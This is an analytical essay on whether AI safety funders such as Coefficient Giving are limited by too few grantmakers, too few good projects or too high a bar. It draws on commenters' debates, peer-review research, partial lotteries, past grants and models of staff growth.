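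This counts against the claim that making one fewer hire leaves millions unspent for a year. A funder short of staff can give more to organisations it already knows, and Coefficient did so within months of Muehlhauser's post. Some of the jump reflects multi-year commitments, such as $70 million for Redwood over two years, but Coefficient was still able to commit the money without first hiring a matching number of staff. Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that may well be true. Small projects, unfamiliar ones and those that nobody has started are the most likely to go unfunded, since a larger grant to Redwood doesn't help them.

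### Five organisations and $50 million

Before those large grants became public, the blogger Scott Alexander had asked why Coefficient needed more people to spend its money. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that could each use another $10 million: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. SFF takes on temporary evaluators, sometimes including Alexander, who look into applicants for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well in that time, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

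Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget. It might want to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer. Its extra spending might do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal. More grantmakers at Coefficient would help in the last two cases, but they would do nothing for an organisation looking for a different funder and little for one whose extra spending falls below the bar.

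Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year. A third suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. That would take very little staff time, and SFF's evaluators would no longer have to guess whether Coefficient had turned a group down or hadn't got to it.

Muehlhauser also said that most of the governance team's new staff time would probably go to strategy and active grantmaking, whereas nearly all SFF grants respond to applications. This is a good answer to Alexander, but it narrows the original claim to a shortage mainly of people who can find gaps and recruit founders, and much less of people who can approve another $10 million for METR. Coefficient's later grants to Redwood and Epoch support Alexander on that last point.

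SFF's experience explains some of the disagreement. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has evaluated for SFF three times, reports that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found an abundance in 2024, and saw many good applicants outgrow what SFF could support in 2025. So SFF was short of money in 2025 while Coefficient was short of staff, and an organisation could miss out on funding from both. Mowshowitz worked far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied on rules of thumb. Temporary evaluators can clearly distribute money, but they may miss things that a full-time grantmaker would catch, as Muehlhauser suspected had happened with some SFF grants.

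### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, also commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, doubted that grantmakers were overstretched. Abramovitch extrapolated an older estimate of the field's size to about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people each. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants, and renewing a well-known group's grant should be quick.

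A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Some renewals are quick, but in others the grantmaker helps with strategy and key hires. One colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security, which Heron then built programmes around. Abramovitch was not convinced, arguing that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should obviously be doing something else, and that almost everybody could in principle work on AI safety.

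Hours per grant are a better guide to the workload than either ratio. At 40 hours each, the rough guess quoted earlier for one Open Philanthropy team, 565 grants would take 22,600 hours, or a year's work for about eleven people. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI grant teams. Even if each grant took twice as long, about 23 people could do the work in a year.

So Abramovitch has a point about answering applications. Unless investigations take far longer than that guess, Coefficient already has enough people to process $1 billion of ordinary grants. The rest of their time must go to active grantmaking, strategy, advice to grantees and management. The case for more staff therefore depends on how much good that other work does, which outsiders can't yet work out.

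### Too few projects, founders or managers

The same facts could mean that Coefficient has more money than good projects. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post described four combinations of money and strong applicants. If strong applicants are plentiful and money is short, a funder needs a few people to rank them. If both are plentiful, the existing staff can lower the bar and approve more, while still screening out harmful projects. If both are short, grantmakers might do better to raise money or run projects themselves. The commenter thought the field was closest to the fourth case, with plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, having more people read proposals won't help much. Hiring makes sense only if active grantmaking works, and the commenter had not seen enough evidence that it does.

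Coefficient Giving partly agrees with this diagnosis. In Project Tailwind, it describes top talent as the bottleneck. Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce but argues that grantmakers with more time can find more of them. If he is right, grantmakers can partly make up for the shortage by spending more hours searching.

Buhl, a commenter with some experience of helping new organisations start, suspected that getting other people to start organisations has large downsides, because a vision for a project is hard to pass on and people capable of carrying it out are usually doing something equally useful already. Buhl's rule of thumb was that starting one organisation yourself usually achieves more than getting others to start two.

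The evidence that founders are scarce is mostly anecdotal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and cites no incubator that has reported a lack of promising founders. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. *AI safety undervalues founders* rejects the related idea that the field lacks good projects. It lists research areas that could absorb many more people, including AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. The essay also argues that if good ideas are scarce, funders should back more long shots and accept that many will fail.

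Part of the difficulty may come from the way funders take applications. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026), an applicant has to spot a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it. The grantmaker has to judge all three at once, so a good idea from the wrong person usually goes unfunded. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates these jobs. It pays $10,000 for a project proposal that it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps find funders and someone to lead the project. Another group, Atlas Computing, wants to employ people full time to find neglected problems and plan projects around them. If outsiders did more of this work, a funder's staff could concentrate on judging whether a particular person can carry out a particular plan. Some of the people Coefficient wants to hire as grantmakers might then be just as useful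 elsewhere.

Within funders, managers may be harder to find than grantmakers. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced staff to manage them, and Hazell agreed that senior people were much scarcer. Coefficient's hiring fits this account. It received more than 1,500 applications for its 2026 round, according to a rejection email posted by an applicant, yet Muehlhauser says it regularly finishes rounds with positions unfilled because too few candidates meet its standard. One reason he gives is that managers' time is scarce.

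That is hard to reconcile with the value Muehlhauser puts on a new grantmaker. If hiring the next-best candidate would keep $30 million from sitting idle, it would be worth many hours of a manager's time. Either managers' time is the real limit, or Coefficient expects the next-best candidate to add much less than Muehlhauser's figure. Bergal's experience at the Long-Term Future Fund, where checking new evaluators' work filled the chair's time, makes the first explanation plausible. Mendel's explanation is closer to the second. Mendel expected a much lower hiring bar to do diffuse harm in the long run, but admitted that the team might have the balance wrong.

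Organisations that receive grants have a similar problem. A good head of operations may let a research group hire several more researchers, but candidates tend to lack either experience or a strong commitment to AI safety. A larger grant won't produce someone with both, at least not quickly.

### Whether the bar is too high

Critics who say Coefficient's bar is too high may mean that it requires too much benefit per dollar or too much evidence. Buhl's question to Muehlhauser was about evidence. If grantmakers are scarce because each spends a long time forming a detailed view of every grant, why not investigate less? Muehlhauser did not reply in the thread, but Hazell wrote in June that, as far as an individual could tell, AI safety funders were already asking for less rigour than a year before. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations.

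*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues more broadly that funders have spent far too little, and far too cautiously, over the past five years. It argues that they should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two or three years, because powerful AI may arrive that soon. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, so it can focus on its most important bets.

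Refusing good proposals makes sense if staff time is scarcer than money. With the bar at one unit of value per dollar, as before, a $200,000 project expected to yield 600,000 units clears it by 400,000. If the project takes 40 hours to investigate, the gain is 10,000 units per hour of staff time. A $10 million project expected to yield 12 million units clears the bar by 2 million, and if it takes 80 hours, the gain is 25,000 units per hour. The small project does far more good per dollar, but a funder with plenty of money and few staff should investigate the large one first. If the small project is refused as a result, the applicant can't tell whether the funder lacked staff time or set its bar too high.

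The bar for benefit per dollar is harder to defend when unspent money is accumulating. Turning down a moderately good project makes sense if the money will do more good later. But Coefficient thinks money that organisations receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years, so an unspent balance is a reason to lower the bar.

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, however, noted that legal and administrative costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, so approving hundreds of extra small grants would raise those costs. And as the bar approaches zero, a smaller mistake is enough to fund a net-negative project.

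### How to tell the shortages apart

Money left over at the end of the year fits all of these explanations. Other evidence distinguishes between them better, and funders could collect most of it from their own records.

| Sign | Too few evaluators | Too few good projects | Bar too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals waiting for a first reading | Many, for months | Few | Few |
| Usual reason for refusal | No time to assess it | Weak plan or team | Good, but not good enough |
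| Effect of adding staff | More grants of similar quality | Few extra grants, or worse ones | Few extra grants |
| Refused projects that another funder backs | Some do very well | Most do badly | Most do well |
| Existing grantees | Wait for renewals they later receive | Have money but can't fill posts | Could hire good people but can't pay them |

At Coefficient in 2025, the first three signs mostly pointed to a shortage of evaluators. Hazell saw good proposals wait or fail for lack of time, and when the technical team grew, it made more grants, of similar quality by its own account. The large grants of 2026 make the shortage less clear, because they moved a lot of money without a matching increase in staff. If their results turn out as good per dollar as those of earlier grants, Coefficient could have made them sooner, and its grantmaking was partly limited by its own caution.

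Nobody seems to have published data on the fourth sign for AI safety, but a funder could approximate it fairly cheaply. It could randomly select 25 proposals that it rejected for lack of time and 25 that it rejected after a full investigation, then pay outside evaluators to assess them without knowing how the funder had handled each one. If many of the first group meet the funder's bar, it needs more evaluators. If the evaluators rate most of the second group as clearly worth funding, the bar is probably too high. If they find few good proposals in either group, the funder is short of good applicants.

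Such a test would miss projects that nobody has proposed, where Coefficient wants to put much of its new staff time. A list of every search for a founder, with the hours spent and the reason it ended, would help cover those. More grantmakers should lead to more organisations if most searches end because the grantmaker had to move on to other work, but will mostly lead to more refusals if searches end because suitable people keep declining.

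## Checking how well expert evaluators pick projects

Hiring more evaluators makes sense only if they pick better projects than a cheaper method would, such as a quick screen followed by a lottery. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety, but researchers have studied it in medicine and other sciences. A simple formula converts their findings into an estimate of what good judgement is worth.

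### What good selection is worth

When a funder scores its applicants and supports those with the highest scores, the formula is:

gain = correlation × selection intensity × spread

The gain is how much better the average funded project is than the average applicant. The correlation measures how closely the evaluators' scores follow the projects' true value, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the funded projects' average score is above the average for all applicants. It depends only on the share of applicants funded. The spread is the standard deviation of true value among the applicants. The formula holds when scores and values are both normally distributed (a bell curve).

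A funder that supports the top 10% has a selection intensity of 1.755. A correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.3 × 1.755, or 0.53 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 1.05. Suppose 100 groups each ask for $1 million, and their projects produce 1 million units of value on average, with a standard deviation of 500,000. Ten projects chosen by lottery would produce about 10 million units. Evaluators with a correlation of 0.3 would raise that to 12.6 million, and evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 to 15.3 million. The weaker evaluators would need about a fifth more money to match the stronger ones, so in this example doubling the correlation is worth up to a fifth of the budget.

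| Share of applicants funded | Selection intensity | Gain at a correlation of 0.3 | Gain at a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.400 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

As funding grows and funders approve a larger share of proposals, good judgement adds less to each grant. But it applies to more grants, so its total benefit keeps rising until funders approve half of the proposals they receive.

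A few AI safety projects may achieve far more than all the rest, so the value of projects probably doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposals would each produce 1,000 units of value, the other 990 would produce one unit each, and the funder can support 100. A lottery would pick one of the ten on average and yield about 1,100 units. An evaluator who gets three of the ten into the top 100 would yield about 3,100 units, and one who gets six would yield about 6,100, regardless of how they rank the other 990.

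In this example, the correlation between score and value is only about 0.08 for the first evaluator and 0.15 for the second, if scores within each group follow a bell curve. So a low correlation doesn't prove that evaluators are useless. A funder who checks a few dozen past grants may find no huge successes among them, and so learn very little about how well an evaluator spots them, which is the skill that matters most. Such a small sample may also miss rare disasters, and an evaluator who stops one very harmful project may do more good than one who ranks all the ordinary projects correctly.

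### Whether reviewers agree

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asks panels of scientists to score its applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about which applications were better. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

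But the NIH had already funded all 25. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how much this matters by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, including weak ones, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 and the average of three reviewers had 0.61. When they kept only the best 70% or fewer, the estimate fell to zero. Part of that fall comes from their method, because they ranked the applications by the same scores they then tested for agreement. Together, the two studies still indicate that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones much better than they can rank the strong ones.

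A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, one funder would have needed eight reviewers per application and another 14. Replacing a few unusually harsh or generous reviewers would not have helped much, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members. Reviewers required to study the application in depth disagreed roughly 6% less.

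Investigators at AI safety funders have an advantage over the Norwegian reviewers, because they can question applicants and call references. But colleagues who read only the investigator's write-up add much less than a second independent opinion would.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested the accuracy of NIH panels in a 2015 paper, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, counting the publications from each grant over five years and the citations to those publications up to 2013. Among applicants with similar publication records, careers and institutions, grants scored one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The panels had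 therefore noticed something about the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery.

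Both teams can be right, because the scores were useful across hundreds of grants even though they were a poor guide to any one. In the second analysis, a score one percentile point worse still went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by 96 citations on average, which is a lot when the median grant received about 128. The real difference may be smaller, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

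Li and Agha also found an exception among the roughly 1% of grants that NIH staff funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile. In this group, grants with worse scores received more citations. This bears on individual grantmakers because it suggests that staff had good reasons for overruling the panels.

Both NIH studies cover only funded projects, so they can't show whether the panels rejected better ones. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by studying papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews of rejected papers. Wang took 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024 and asked which papers the conference should have added with room for 10% more. The rejected papers with the best average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers picked by lottery. Papers with one unusually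 enthusiastic reviewer did no better than those picked by lottery.

This is a reason for caution about golden tickets, which let one enthusiastic evaluator overrule colleagues. The evidence isn't decisive, because golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs and Wang measured average citations. Wang could also trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. And the ICLR reviewers judged finished papers, whereas a grantmaker has to judge a plan and the people who will carry it out.

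### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't reliably rank good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws lots among the rest. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used this design. Its weakness is that an outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which the funder supports the best proposals automatically and uses the lottery only for the middle group.

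The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% and that about 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold in each round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change probably came from who applied. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet have enough data on what the research achieved.

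Austria's main science funder, the FWF, gives €50,000 to €175,000 to unusual projects through its 1000 Ideas programme, which uses anonymous applications and a lottery among those that a jury considers fundable. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery, and signs of novelty mattered more. Citation results also varied more than in the FWF's ordinary programme, as expected from riskier projects. The programme had cost €16.3 million, and grantees reported €47.5 million in later funding.

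These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the lottery contributed, because the programme also differs from ordinary grants in its anonymity, small budgets and open tolerance of failure. The FWF commissioned the evaluation. About half of the unsuccessful applicants surveyed associated the lottery with a greater risk of funding poor projects.

A lottery also gives a funder a fair comparison group, which expert selection can't. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so any later difference between them shows what the money did. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) used New Zealand's lottery this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reported that the results were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few people.

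AI safety funders could use a partial lottery for small grants to individual researchers, where they receive many similar proposals. This would save only some of the reviewing time, because someone would still have to read every proposal to apply the threshold, and the British Academy's experience suggests that more people would apply. Reviewers would also have to screen out net-negative projects at that stage, which often takes private information and careful investigation. A lottery wouldn't help with active grantmaking, where a funder may have only one suitable founder for a project.

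### The record of AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving's best-known success began with a small grant in 2019, when the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became the training programme MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says MATS now runs several groups a year of about 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full time in AI safety and security.

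If the grant made MATS possible, that one success might justify the $25 million cost of a hundred grants of the same size, even if the other 99 failed. But Coefficient hasn't said how many similar grants it made at the time, or how the others turned out. MATS also accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and some of the people it accepts would have entered the field without it, so the 80% figure overstates the program's effect.

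Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is much more controversial. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and much less from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

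Critics think the grant gave money and respectability to an organisation that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders argue that OpenAI would probably have grown anyway, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in it two years later, and that a seat on the board was worth having. Nine years on, well-informed people still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm. The answer depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which record-keeping cannot establish. If the critics are right, the harm from this one grant may outweigh the good from many successful small grants.

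Two reviews have covered ordinary grants more systematically. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher outside the Long-Term Future Fund, used public information to assess 23 of the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. Sempere judged that six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as expected, and six had disappointed or failed. The other six had too little information to judge. In 2022 Open Philanthropy checked several hundred forecasts that its staff had written into grant documents across all causes, and found their probabilities fairly accurate. But many such forecasts are about milestones like hiring staff or publishing a paper, which a project can reach without making AI any safer.

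Neither check covered the applicants who were turned down. To learn whether it chooses well, a funder has to compare the projects it supported with those it refused, but it usually loses touch with the refused applicants. They don't have to send it reports, and many drop their ideas, as 37% of unsuccessful applicants in the Austrian survey said they would. Others find money elsewhere, perhaps for a different version of the project. Even with good records, the comparison would be difficult, because the money itself may help funded groups achieve more.

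Successes are also easier to publicise than failures. A successful organisation keeps a website and grows, while a failed one may leave nothing behind. Grantmakers use success stories to recruit staff and donors, and they have little reason to embarrass a small group by announcing that it wasted a grant. But grantmakers also say that some of their best results, particularly in policy, are too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, though it means donors have to take the most important part of the record on trust.

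### The dispute over formal criteria

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money, accused AI safety funders of relying on intuition. Five large funders had received the criticism in advance, and none of their corrections changed its main point. When Open Philanthropy rejected the group, it mentioned doubts about the group's political skills but gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview, which also rejected the group, said only that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

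The critic proposed a remedy used in public grants for homelessness services, where they had worked for five years. Funders there published the points available for each criterion, asked independent judges to score every application, and averaged the results. An AI safety funder could do the same and still overrule the scores, as long as it wrote down why. The critic argued that this would help applicants plan and make it harder for evaluators to favour people and projects they liked. It might also correct what the critic saw as a bias towards research over political advocacy.

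Funders had several answers. One grantmaker expected organisations to chase any published target, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. Another said that nobody could estimate cost-effectiveness correctly in this field, so evaluators had to make their best overall judgement. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, and doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, though many foundations and government agencies do. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, judgement and awareness of risks, but it weighed them together without scoring them.

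The critic had a personal stake, and the funders may have been right to reject the group. The research on peer review also suggests that a scoring sheet wouldn't make evaluators much more accurate. The Norwegian reviewers disagreed a great deal even though they all used a seven-point scale and three of the four funders have used the same three criteria since 2019. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring only small improvements.

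The better argument for written scores is that someone can later compare them with results. A rejection based on a general impression can't be tested this way, because nobody can say afterwards how confident the evaluator was or which part of the judgement was wrong. A single number, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's score from −5 to +5, is enough for this comparison.

### A test on past decisions

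A funder that has kept its scores could test how well they predicted the usefulness of applicants' later work. From applications made two or three years ago, it would randomly choose 100 that it funded and 100 that it refused. Two outside assessors would each spend about an hour on every applicant, finding out what the applicant has done since and rating how useful it was, without seeing the original score or decision. At $100 an hour, the 400 hours of work would cost about $40,000, which is less than many single grants. A fund that received as many applications as the Long-Term Future Fund did would have plenty to choose from.

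The funder would then calculate the correlation between its original scores and the new ratings separately for each group, so that the effect of the money didn't distort the result. With 100 applications in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.2 in either direction, which is small enough to tell a correlation of 0.3 from zero, or 0.6 from 0.3. The true correlations would probably be somewhat higher than the measured ones, because the assessors would make mistakes too.

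Since a few projects may matter more than all the others, the assessors should also name the ten best results and any that seem harmful. If most of the ten best came from rejected applicants, the funder would have a serious problem, even if its scores predicted the results of ordinary projects well.

The most useful test would compare how well two scores predict a project's results: the score after a first reading and the score after a full investigation. If the later score predicts much better, the investigators' hours are improving the funder's choices, and hiring more investigators is a good use of money. If both scores predict equally well, the funder could decide most cases after the first reading and keep full investigations for proposals that might do harm or that an investigator could help improve.

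## Expanding established funders: hiring, larger grants and lighter checks

An established funder can give away more money by hiring more investigators or by having each one spend less time checking each dollar. Coefficient Giving tried both in 2026.

### The 2026 hiring round

That spring, Coefficient Giving advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists to join five teams working on AI and biosecurity. The job posting, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, offered starting pay of about $152,000 to $320,000, depending on level and location, and encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient had extended the deadline from 17 May to 24 May because it had too few applications.

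Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications by the final count, or about 150 for each of ten posts, according to the rejection email quoted earlier. A funder can easily receive that many applications and still find few people it wants to hire, though the person who posted the email concluded that the shortage of grantmakers was imaginary. Someone in the same discussion suspected Coefficient of extending the deadline to make itself look more selective. According to the email, the candidates who stood out already knew the field well, proposed important projects that others had neglected, and reasoned clearly about uncertainty in a short written assignment.

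Coefficient Giving puts a lot of work into finding such people. Its recruiting lead explains in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) that staff read every application themselves and usually set a paid work test before any interview. A test may take the candidate five hours, and grading a full round may take staff a week. Coefficient would sometimes rather lose a candidate who doesn't have time for the test than hire someone without good information about them.

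Several commenters thought this standard was too high for a funder that says it is desperate for staff. They suggested hiring more managers, making offers to runners-up, or choosing by lottery among everyone who met a minimum standard. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient sometimes hires runners-up, but never anyone below its bar. A lottery would only help if more people cleared the bar than Coefficient had openings, but Muehlhauser says too few do.

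They also disagreed about seniority. Hazell had said that the people in short supply were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander objected that if this was true, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of people would put effort into hopeless applications. Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell. He said that specialist and senior posts need experience but generalist posts often don't, and named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom directed a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers needn't be senior, which leaves the supply of supervisors as the limit.

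### How fast a staff of 50 can grow

A simple model shows how much that limit matters:

yearly growth = share of staff who can supervise × recruits per supervisor ÷ years of training − share who leave

Suppose ten of a funder's 50 grantmakers (20%) can supervise. Each supervisor trains two recruits at a time, training takes a year, and 10% of the staff leave each year. Growth is then 20% × 2 ÷ 1 − 10%, or 30% a year. The table compares this with slower and faster training.

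| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits per supervisor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of training | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 30% | 70% |
| Independent grantmakers after one year | 52 | 65 | 85 |
| After three years | 55 | 110 | 246 |

In the model, a fifth of the staff can always supervise, however new they are. If no recruit is ready to supervise within three years and all ten original supervisors stay, the middle case reaches 91 people instead of 110.

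The middle case is close to Coefficient's past growth of 26% to 36% a year. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, has grown faster. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years, or 44% a year. But GiveWell's researchers can often use clinical trials and explicit cost estimates, which a manager can check line by line, so their training may be easier to speed up.

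In the middle funding forecast, the field's money more than doubles in 2027, and neither rate of staff growth would keep up that year. If staff grew by 30%, each grantmaker would have to direct about two thirds more money than in 2026.

Training also takes time from people who would otherwise be making grants. Suppose each recruit needs 15% of a supervisor's time and does half as much useful work as an independent grantmaker. In the middle case, the 20 recruits would add the work of ten people, and supervising them would take up the time of three. But if supervisors had to redo most of the work, as Bergal did at the Long-Term Future Fund, the recruits might add the work of only two people, and the team would get less done than before.

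This is the best argument for Coefficient's high bar. It is weaker for a funder that expects much more money in two years, because recruits who become independent after a difficult first year will be available by then.

### Training people before hiring them

Fellowships could shorten training by giving people experience before a funder hires them, but there are currently few. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* (August 2026) found no well-developed route into the work. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours but has little to gain from this conclusion.

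A MATS placement with Coefficient's technical team is one of the closest things to an apprenticeship in grantmaking. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows help lead investigations, pitch neglected projects to possible grantees and may write part of a request for proposals. They have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker. Another route is the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a centre that hosts many AI safety organisations. Constellation started a five-month strategy and governance stream in September 2026, with more than 25 mentors, some from Coefficient.

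It is too early to know whether Astra or MATS will produce many grantmakers. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first group now work full time in AI safety, but it doesn't say how many make grants, and the new stream runs until February 2027. MATS has not published results for its Coefficient placements. Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities, covers grantmaking in a broader course on philanthropy. Comments under Muehlhauser's post mentioned a BlueDot course on AI safety grantmaking, but its developer was still looking for help designing it.

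Another proposal in that discussion was to let many people make very small grants part time, then give larger budgets to those who did well. BlueDot's small grants and SFF's part-time evaluators show that the first step is possible, but neither programme seems to lead regularly to a full-time job. Judging people by their grants' results would also be a slow and unreliable way to decide whom to promote. With only 20 grants, the margin of error on the correlation between someone's scores and the projects' results would be more than ±0.4, so a poor evaluator could easily look good by luck. A manager would learn more from reading the person's reasons for each decision.

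The same commenter suggested recruiting strong forecasters. Their predictions come true or fail within months, so a funder can check their record before hiring them. But a grantmaker also has to find founders, judge character and improve plans, and nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters are good at these tasks. A funder could test a few forecasters by asking them to assess old proposals whose results it already knows.

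Recruiting experienced grantmakers from other fields would address the shortage of supervisors more directly. 80,000 Hours thinks someone from a major foundation could be a strong candidate after learning the basics of AI safety. Such a person already knows how to manage investigators and may learn the subject faster than a new graduate learns to manage.

### Larger grants and fewer conditions

A funder can also distribute more money with its existing staff by making larger and longer grants. Replacing three one-year grants with one three-year grant saves two renewal reviews, but the funder gives up two chances to stop funding the grantee.

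Kairos, for example, runs training programmes for people entering AI safety and had three employees in January 2026. Coefficient has since committed $50 million to it over two years (Kairos, 2026). Kairos now has 12 employees and wants 18 by the end of the year. At that size, the grant comes to about $1.4 million per employee per year, though much of the money will presumably pay for events, participants and new projects. Commenters congratulated Kairos but warned about growing too quickly and starting too many things at once. One asked how it would keep the people it trained from speeding up AI development.

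A grant like this transfers some of the checking to the grantee. Kairos will choose the trainees, and it plans to start an incubator that will choose new organisations. Its largest research programme received 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, so Kairos has a screening problem too. Coefficient has to assess how well Kairos chooses, which takes less time than assessing every trainee, but a mistake about Kairos matters much more than a mistake about one trainee.

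Lowering the funding bar seems to move less money than making larger grants. GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. It lowered its cost-effectiveness bar from eight times its benchmark to six, and estimates this will add around $90 million, about 15% of the increase. GiveWell attributes the rest partly to a larger, more experienced staff and a deliberate search for bigger opportunities.

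Unrestricted grants, which let an organisation spend the money as it sees fit, can take more time to set up but save time later. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for unrestricted support than for single projects because it had to assess everything the organisation did.

MacKenzie Scott has given more money this way than almost anyone. *MacKenzie Scott’s Nearly $20 Billion in Donations Has Had a ‘Transformative Effect’* (Shibu, 2025) put the total at $19.2 billion since 2019, given without restrictions to more than 2,450 nonprofits. Many foundation leaders worried that small groups couldn't handle such large gifts, that other donors would withdraw, or that recipients would face a sudden shortfall when the money ran out.

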